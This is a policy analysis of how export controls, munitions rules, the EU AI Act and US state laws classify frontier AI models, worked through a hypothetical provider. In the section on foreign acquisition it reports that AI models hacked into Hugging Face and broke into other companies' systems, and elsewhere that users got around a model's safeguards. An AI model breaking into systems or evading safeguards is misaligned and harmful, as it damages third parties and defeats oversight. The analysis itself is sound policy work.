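The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, for which the Act sets separate duties. Larkfield therefore could not avoid those duties by selling some copies of its model to armies. If it trained a model solely for a defense ministry, the wording would leave unclear whether the duties applied. Another sentence of Article 2(3) exempts areas outside EU law. That exemption would probably cover a purely military model, but a cautious provider would want the ministry to confirm this in writing.

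Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* predicts that the exclusion will achieve less than governments hoped when they added it late in the negotiations. The Act covers policing and public security but not national security, which is hard to separate from them. For example, an intelligence service and a police counter-terrorism unit might ask the same system the same question about the same suspect. EU courts have also applied EU law to duties that governments placed on private telecoms companies in the name of national security. A private provider has a weaker case than a ministry for arguing that its conduct is outside the EU's authority.

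### One model, a hospital and an army

Suppose Larkfield adapts its main model into a triage system that reads patient notes and suggests whom to treat first. It offers the system to a hospital in Utrecht and to the Dutch army's medical corps.

Larkfield has put one product on the market for two purposes, only one of which is excluded from the Act. The whole product must comply with the Act, so Larkfield cannot leave the documentation out of the army's copy. But the army's use of the product in a field hospital is outside the Act, so the rules on how customers must operate such a system apply to the civilian hospital and not to the medical corps.

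Larkfield could instead build a second version for the army alone, trained on battlefield injuries and never offered to anyone else. The Act would exclude that version from the start, but the general-purpose model underneath would still be on the civilian market, and its provider would still have duties. If a flood then hit Limburg and the army lent its doctors and the military version to a civilian hospital for two weeks, the Act would cover the system during that time, and the army would be responsible for its compliance. The paperwork is unlikely to be completed during a flood, so the army has a reason to buy the compliant version from the start.

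Export law classifies the two sales differently. Neither is an EU export if Larkfield supplies the system from Dublin. If it sends the weights from California, both are US exports, and Larkfield must check the army's version against the munitions list because of the data used to tune it. Building a separate military version can therefore free Larkfield from the AI Act while making the ITAR more likely to apply.

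### The United Kingdom

British law puts military and dual-use items in one consolidated list, and exporting a listed item without the right licence is a crime. The dual-use part grew out of the EU's earlier regulation and still resembles Annex I. In Northern Ireland, the current EU Regulation applies directly. The United Kingdom has also listed some emerging technologies without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Strong & Herd's *Export Controls* describes a national entry for quantum computers that uses technical criteria such as the number of physical qubits. There is no comparable entry for general-purpose models, and one would need similarly measurable criteria.

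Most British cases depend on location. Under the UK guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), the destination of a transfer is the intended recipient's location, regardless of the data's route or the server's location. If British officials listed Larkfield's weights and its London office stored them in Iceland, the office would need no licence as long as only people in Britain opened them. Opening them in Toronto would be a transfer to Canada, even if a British employee did so on a business trip and showed them to nobody. Apart from some rules for UK persons overseas, nationality is irrelevant, so the Indian engineer could work on the file in London without a licence.

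The guidance was written for drawings and manuals, and British lawyers describe its effect on hosted models differently. Global Sanctions, a legal information service, states that software as a service is generally not an export if no executable software changes hands. 3PB, a barristers' chambers, considers a trained model's weights to be technology and warns that transfers by API (the interface through which one program calls another) or remote access can be exports. Both can be right, because a person who logs in and copies controlled weights has received technology, which is not true of someone who only asks the model for a translation. Like American providers, British ones also face the problem of screening answers for controlled details.

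Listing model weights as controlled technology could affect safety testing. The guidance requires a licence before penetration testing if testers abroad are likely to see controlled technology. Larkfield could still let overseas testers prompt its model, but it would need a licence to let them examine the weights.

Publication is also riskier in Britain than in the United States. In Britain, technology is in the public domain if anyone can obtain it freely and no restriction other than copyright limits its spread. It does not qualify if it requires a password or if a supplier controls access. Intending to publish is not enough, so sending controlled research abroad for peer review needs a licence even if a journal will print it a month later. Under this approach, unlike that of BIS, the first upload of listed weights might need a licence.

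For unlisted items, the end-use rules matter most. *Export controls*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, tells companies not to export anything they suspect might help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The rules also cover some transfers of software and technology within the country. Suspicion is a low threshold, and a provider that monitors its users will have more grounds for suspicion than one that does not. That seems a poor incentive, although a provider that deliberately avoided monitoring would find it hard to defend itself after an attack.

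### China's three lists

China controls sensitive exports under two bodies of law. The first is the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 set out the licensing system for dual-use items. The second is foreign trade law, under which a catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has translated the catalogue, counts it as one of three major control lists. The other two cover dual-use items.

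China's dual-use regulations can apply to foreign companies. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that in October 2025 China extended some controls to goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much as the United States does with its own. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* reports the trade scholar Cui Fan's view that this was a moderate use of Article 49 of the regulations, in response to the United States expanding its controls the month before. In November 2025, China suspended the measures for a year. It has not used Article 49 for AI models, but the article is not limited to minerals.

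The most important step for AI came through the catalogue. On 16 October 2026, 商务部 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce, and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. The revised catalogue had apparently not taken effect by early December. The magazine journalist Rong Zhihui (荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*) and the Xinhua news agency, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), describe the main AI entries:

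| Technology | Export banned | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of a model with 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten |
| AI agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, the defense industry or core government work | Agents above set scores, such as coordinating 60 agents at once or using 200 outside tools |
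| Cyber tools | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |

The compute figure matches the American one in the former ECCN 4E091. China's draft adds two alternative criteria, so a model trained more efficiently is still covered if it is large or ranks highly. The ranking test is weak because a model can lose its place when a competitor releases a better one, and exporters will need to know whose ranking counts. The ministry promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to CCTV News.

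The entry for flaw discovery covers the activity that Wassenaar members had to protect in 2017. Unless the final version exempts disclosure to software makers, a Chinese researcher may need a licence to share a flaw-discovery tool with a foreign colleague for defensive work. The agent entries explicitly classify technology by its purpose. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from an account linked to Chinese state media, explains that restricted agent technology becomes prohibited when its main use is in defense or another highly sensitive field.

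China's rules on remote access are clearer than those of the United States. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Selling access through an API, app, website or hosted service is not an export of the model's technology, and neither is putting a light version on a customer's device. Installing a restricted model abroad is an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. If Larkfield were Chinese, it would need no licence to serve its shipping customer in Singapore, but it would need one for the copy on the foreign ministry's network.

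Published technology is outside the proposed controls, and developers can get automatic licences to release more. Regulators had considered stricter controls. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that they consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of weights and the transfer of important training data. The draft's leniency toward open models has a large practical effect. Rong counts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE is closed and so unable to rely on the exclusion for published technology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten and is free for anyone to download, so the restriction would barely affect it.

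Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register before they sell listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of its owner to a foreign party. They must name the recipient, the use and the expected price. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. So far this is a fairly light reporting duty, but it could cover training methods as well as finished weights because the model entry refers to core technology.

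The clause on ownership follows the case of Manus, whose developers built an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. As Rong recounts, Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the body that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. China could object to the purchase without any files being exported, because buying the company would have transferred its technology.

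### When two states classify the same model differently

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that a multinational moving software or technology between countries is likely to face several regimes at once. Many differences between these regimes only add to a provider's work. For example, if the United States requires a licence for a file and Britain does not, the company gets the American licence. Compliance is harder when obeying one government means disobeying another.

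Staffing can create a conflict between US and British law. If Larkfield had received an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, it would have had to bar British engineers in London from their work because of their nationality. British equality law generally forbids employers from treating staff worse for that reason, and a US government order is not clearly a defense.

Requests from regulators can also create a conflict between EU law and another country's export controls. EU officials may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for technical documents and, in some cases, access to the model itself. Suppose a Chinese company offers a closed model with 2 trillion parameters in Europe. Using servers in China to answer European users' prompts is not an export under the draft rules. Sending EU officials a detailed account of how the company trained the model might be one, since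 restricted technology would then leave China. Chinese authorities could refuse permission, and the EU could penalise the company for not providing the information. An American provider would face the same problem if BIS listed weights or training methods again.

In August 2026 China's justice ministry found that the EU's cross-border subsidy investigation of the retailer JD.com amounted to improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. An AI company asked for its training records could face a similar dispute.

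Products that combine models from two countries may cause the most trouble. Suppose Larkfield buys the weights of a closed Chinese model, combines them with its own and sells the result to a bank in Brazil. China controls the transfer to Larkfield. Once the file is in Oregon, the EAR may apply to it too. If China applied Article 49 to models, Larkfield might need approval from both governments for the sale to Brazil, and either could refuse because of the other's involvement. Keeping the two models as separate files would help, as it does with weapon-specific training, because Larkfield could remove the Chinese model and still have something to sell.

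## What each classification would change about safety obligations

Two governments can both license a sale of Larkfield's model without either asking whether the model is dangerous. Most duties to test models, secure them and report incidents come from AI safety laws, which apply to Larkfield before any export official or military buyer classifies it.

### The duties a provider already has

If Larkfield earns more than $500 million a year and trained its main model with more than 10^26 operations, it counts as a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Larkfield must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent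 danger of death or serious injury. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 lets Larkfield choose which tests to run. It also defines incidents narrowly, counting theft of the weights only if it leads to death or injury. Two exceptions matter for defense work: the Act excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it lets developers redact published documents to protect national security.

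New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028.

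The EU's AI Act requires more testing than SB 53 does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware. Larkfield has these duties if it offers the model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

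The United States has no comparable federal statute. In June 2026 Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Congress is at an impasse and President Trump opposes federal legislation. Executive Order 14434 told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" but did not change the scope of existing law. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order also started work on a new statutory definition. Future federal duties could therefore cover different systems from the state ones.

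### Voluntary review and the September accord

Federal safety policy has relied on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a broader scheme.

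Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get early access. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

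Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public could not see the thresholds or which models they covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the finished framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published, and that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Larkfield could ask officials about its own model but could not check whether they applied the same threshold to a larger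 rival.

The review may not be voluntary in practice. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a company to stay out. But taking part did not protect Anthropic, which had shown the government Fable 5 before release and still received the export order ten days after Trump signed the executive order. Companies therefore have less reason to volunteer bad news about their models.

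The second voluntary arrangement is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed with Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, staff with enough power to act on problems, outside evaluation, and review by an independent board committee. The auditors are to judge whether systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

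The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to form a monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and will aim to hold the board committee's review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise and still release its next model before anyone has audited it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

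State law could make these promises partly enforceable. If Larkfield signed the accord and wrote the same commitments into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could penalise it for breaking them. A company could avoid that risk by leaving the commitments out of its framework.

### Export and munitions classification

If Commerce put Larkfield's weights back on the control list, Larkfield would have to screen recipients of the weights, apply for licences and keep records. It would not have to test the model, limit what American customers do with it or report a theft. Weight security would improve only where BIS made security a condition, as it did for foreign storage sites in 2025. A listing would also give a provider that wants to avoid licensing a reason to publish its weights, because unrestricted publication takes them outside the EAR.

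Inside the company, the listing would mostly affect foreign staff. If BIS listed the weights as technology, an Indian engineer would need a licence to open them. Under the usual definition of a release, a foreign evaluator could still send prompts to the model without a licence. But the listing would hinder more thorough tests, because the evaluator would need a licence to study the weights and learn why the model gives a dangerous answer, or to retrain the model and see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

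A licence requirement for remote access would affect almost everyone who studies or uses the model. Larkfield would have to learn its users' nationalities, including those of users inside the United States. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June order to state that it might collect citizenship and nationality data. Better identity checks could help a provider catch a banned user who opens a second account, but citizenship shows little about someone's intentions. Foreign evaluators could no longer even send prompts until they had a licence.

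Requiring a license for access creates no general duty to test or report, but it gives officials bargaining power. When Commerce lifted the June order, it recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect security risks and report malicious activity. These commitments resemble safety obligations, but they apply to only one company, and Commerce decides what counts as a breach.

Munitions status would restrict Larkfield more than either of these. Larkfield would have to register, get approval for foreign users and staff, and probably get approval before publishing the weights. Strict limits on who may see the weights would encourage Larkfield to guard them better. Under section 126.1 of the ITAR, anyone who knows of a transfer of a defense article to a country under a US arms embargo must immediately inform the State Department. Larkfield would therefore probably have to report a Chinese group's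 theft of its weights, even if nobody had been hurt and SB 53 required no report.

Even so, the ITAR would not require Larkfield to find out what its model can do. The regulations would also slow work with the foreign biosecurity experts whom Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to consult, unless the State Department exempted approved evaluators.

### Duties borrowed from satellites and chemicals

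An operator's licence modelled on satellite law would cover Larkfield's sales at home as well as abroad. Congress would have to create it. Larkfield might then have to submit the results of tests for dangerous abilities, report anomalies within seven days and admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice. In an emergency, officials could order it to stop serving a group of users or answering questions on a dangerous subject. The Indian engineer could keep her job, because the licence would not depend on staff nationality, although officials would want to know about foreign owners.

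The inspectors would be officials, so the licence would not by itself give university researchers access to the model. A legislature could require the licensee to admit independent evaluators and let them publish their findings after a short security review. It would also have to decide what happens to downloaded weights, since everyone who runs a copy could otherwise need a licence.

Under a system of declared facilities, modelled on the chemicals rules, obligations would start earlier. Larkfield would have to tell the government about a large training run before beginning it, write a security plan for the servers and have the government vet anyone able to copy the weights. Inspectors would check that the training matched the declaration. The system would also cover a model that Larkfield used only internally, which most export rules would cover only if foreign staff had access to it.

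Vetting would treat foreign staff more fairly than a deemed-export rule does, because it checks each person's record for specific signs of danger. But the watchlist checks that chemical plants lost access to in 2023 looked for suspected terrorists, and a foreign intelligence officer may have a clean record. Vetting for AI would also need to cover finances, travel and contacts, which would make it slower and more intrusive.

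### Suppliers, excluded companies and compelled companies

A contract with the Department of War could make Larkfield protect its model weights better, because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires security standards for the AI the department buys. Defense contractors that hold certain military information must also report cyber incidents affecting it within 72 hours. But "any lawful use" terms would remove Larkfield's own limits on lawful military use, and the department's preference for fast delivery could leave less time for testing.

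SB 53 would do little to fill this gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal uses. If the work is classified, foreign staff generally cannot take part and independent researchers cannot repeat the tests. The safety of the military version then depends on the department's testers, whose results the public may never see.

Excluding Larkfield as a supply-chain risk would add no safety obligation. Its civilian model would stay on sale with the same safeguards, subject to the same state and European laws, but the department would stop checking each new version. Larkfield's relations with the government could also become awkward, because Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force with which Larkfield agreed its December safety deadlines.

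The Defense Production Act could add to a company's safety obligations or weaken them, depending on which power officials used. They could require every large developer to report test results and how it secures its model weights, as President Biden's 2023 order did. They could also order a company to supply its model without a contractual ban on dangerous uses.

The table assumes that Larkfield already has each status and leaves out the state and European duties, which mostly continue alongside it.

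| Status | Duties existing law would impose | Duties a new rule would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Listed item | Recipient screening, licences and records; licences for foreign staff if weights count as technology | Testing, incident reports, weight security at home |
| Licensed access | Licences for the foreign users an order names | Testing, incident reports, checks on domestic users |
| Defense article | Registration; licences for foreign users and staff; notice of transfers to embargoed countries | Testing, limits on domestic use, an exemption for evaluators |
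| Licensed operator | None, because no AI licence exists | Test filings, anomaly reports, inspections, temporary use limits |
| Declared facility | None, because no such scheme exists | Declarations, security plans, staff vetting, inspections |
| Contractor | Information security and some cyber-incident reports | Independent testing, limits on lawful but dangerous uses |
| Excluded supplier | None | All of them |
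| Compelled company | Reports, or supply on the government's terms | A duty to run tests, protection for safety limits |

None of these classifications currently requires a provider to test its model for danger, unless officials write that condition into a particular licence or contract.

### Foreign acquisition and harm at home

People who argue that national-security classification makes models safer assume that the main danger is a foreign power acquiring them. This worry is reasonable because a foreign intelligence service has money and skilled staff, and American prosecutors can rarely reach its officers. Export controls also work quickly. Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes, whereas a court case or a new regulation would have taken weeks at least.

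But export licensing of customers would not have prevented the serious incidents of summer 2026, which began with developers' own models rather than a foreign purchase or theft. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face hack. A legal duty to investigate such warnings, or to let an outside evaluator see them, would have addressed the problem more directly.

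A control based on nationality would also fail to prevent misuse by Americans. The June order restricted foreign persons because officials believed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using the model with the same weakness. The executive order of 2 June addresses domestic misuse by directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution may deter some of them, but it usually starts after the damage is done.

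Civil claims might also deter developers. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident and that Anthropic warned investors that its models' autonomy could bring unpredictable legal claims. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that liability and regulation are necessary because the public bears costs that developers do not. Liability applies to domestic harm as readily as to foreign harm, but a company could not pay for a true catastrophe.

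### What officials can do with a licence

Supporters of classification can also argue that a company will accept testing if it needs a licence to sell. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic strengthened its security to get its models back. OpenAI reportedly agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations and worked closely with officials before its July debut. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. The export order may have influenced OpenAI and Google, but Google's agreement with Commerce and the June executive order both came before it.

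Without a published standard, however, a company cannot know when it has done enough. Reddie notes Anthropic's reply that the reported weakness also affected models that had been available for months. He adds that nobody can yet build a model that is impossible to misuse, so a rule requiring perfect safeguards would forbid every useful frontier model. A workable standard would specify how hard a safeguard must be to defeat and how quickly the provider must respond when someone defeats it.

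The order may also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. According to Reddie, officials learned of the weakness in this case from an Amazon researcher, through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The report led within days to the worldwide withdrawal of two models. A provider that expects the same result has a reason to keep outside testers away or impose strict secrecy on them. Giving providers a fixed time to repair a fault, except in an emergency, would make it safer for them to invite scrutiny.

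Procurement gives the government a different kind of leverage. Hegseth used it to remove limits, and rivals reportedly accepted terms that Anthropic refused. Larkfield could conclude that restrictions, unlike permissive policies, put future contracts at risk. It might keep its commercial safeguards but never develop equivalent ones for military customers. A buyer could reverse that incentive by paying for independent tests, including tests of whether a model refuses tasks it should, and favouring the bidder whose model performed best.

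### The cost of secrecy

Secret testing has advantages. A public benchmark for hacking could give attackers useful examples, and a developer could train its model to score well on it without making the model safer. Classified benchmarks avoid much of this. The government also has information about foreign attacks that it cannot give to every AI company.

Keeping a dangerous test question secret does little harm, but secrecy about whether a threshold exists, what type of model is covered or why a restriction was imposed prevents outsiders from checking officials' work. In June, four members of Congress had to ask Commerce which evaluations supported its order. A researcher cannot point out that a benchmark misses an important attack if the benchmark's scope is unknown. The legal protection for whistleblowers may also become less useful, since an engineer generally cannot give a classified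 test result to an uncleared state official.

The June shutdown is a small but direct example of the effect on safety work. Foreign staff at Anthropic could not lawfully use the two models for two weeks, even though some of those staff might have helped repair the safeguard. Legion's Canadian employees lost a product they used for legal work. Foreign researchers outside the approved organisations had to wait until Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

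Defenders lost access as well. Anthropic had supplied Mythos to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the US government, and the model reportedly found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades. Lutnick's 26 June letter restored access for approved operators and defenders of critical infrastructure after 14 days. It is not known how many flaws went unrepaired because of the interruption. The interruption also worked against the 2 June executive order, which directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

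Commerce restored approved users' access to Mythos 5 before it restored public access to Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had extra safeguards. Officials evidently trusted checks on users more than those safeguards, at least while Anthropic was repairing them. This supports keeping a permanent list of vetted defenders and evaluators, at home and abroad, who could retain access when the public version goes offline. An export order could include this list from its first day.

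Classification is therefore most useful when the danger comes from a particular recipient getting a particular model. It helps much less when a model misbehaves while in its developer's possession, and a badly drafted order can hinder the people trying to fix the model.

### Amodei's proposal for a dedicated statute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would place safety duties directly on developers. He first argued in June that Trump's executive order should go further by requiring testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that in four years models had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while legislation moved slowly.

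The framework Anthropic published with the essay would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). Independent evaluators would test these models, and the government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. If Larkfield finished such a model on 1 March, it could not use the model to develop the next one until between 30 April and 30 May. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

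None of these duties depends on an export, a military customer or a user's nationality. Evaluators could examine Larkfield's model before the shipping company, the engineer, the public or the ministry received it. They could also examine a model that only Larkfield's researchers used. If evaluators had found the weakness in Fable 5 under such a law, officials could have applied criteria that Congress had written and ordered repairs for all users instead of singling out foreigners.

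David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The objection is that established companies welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors cannot afford them. The June framework partly addresses this by exempting companies below its revenue and spending thresholds. A fast-growing rival would still eventually lose the exemption and might then face tests built around Anthropic's methods. Open meetings on the tests and public funding for evaluators would reduce that risk. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to the secret review framework, because the largest companies have seen rules that many of their competitors have not.

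Another difficulty is that many of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions that Amodei's plan needs do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a rival proposal from OpenAI specified these far less fully than it specified the override of state laws. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its framework that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline and that it was more confident about some parts than others.

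That is a good reason to introduce the duties in stages. Congress could begin by requiring incident reports, security for model weights and access for evaluators, which need fewer new measurements. Once evaluators had shown that different teams reached similar results on the same model, Congress could add the power to block a release. A blocking order would need a deadline and an appeal, partly because a developer might challenge it as a prior restraint. The disadvantage of waiting is that a developer could release a dangerous model before the power to block it exists.

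The exemption for smaller companies also creates a safety risk. A company with little revenue could fine-tune a powerful open model to help attackers while spending far less than $1 billion. A lower threshold based on tested abilities would cover that company, but officials would first have to know it existed. An American statute also could not force a foreign developer to withdraw weights that people had already downloaded.

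Export law would still be needed even under a good statute. Larkfield's model might be safe enough for public use through monitored servers, but a hostile army that received the weights could retrain the model and run it in secret. The statute could govern testing and release, and export licences could govern transfers of the weights.

Congress would also have to decide whether the statute covers models built only for the Department of War. If it copied the EU's military exclusion, the models with the fewest limits on use could also have the least independent testing. Congress could instead assign testing to evaluators with security clearances who do not answer to the department and report to the congressional committees that oversee it.
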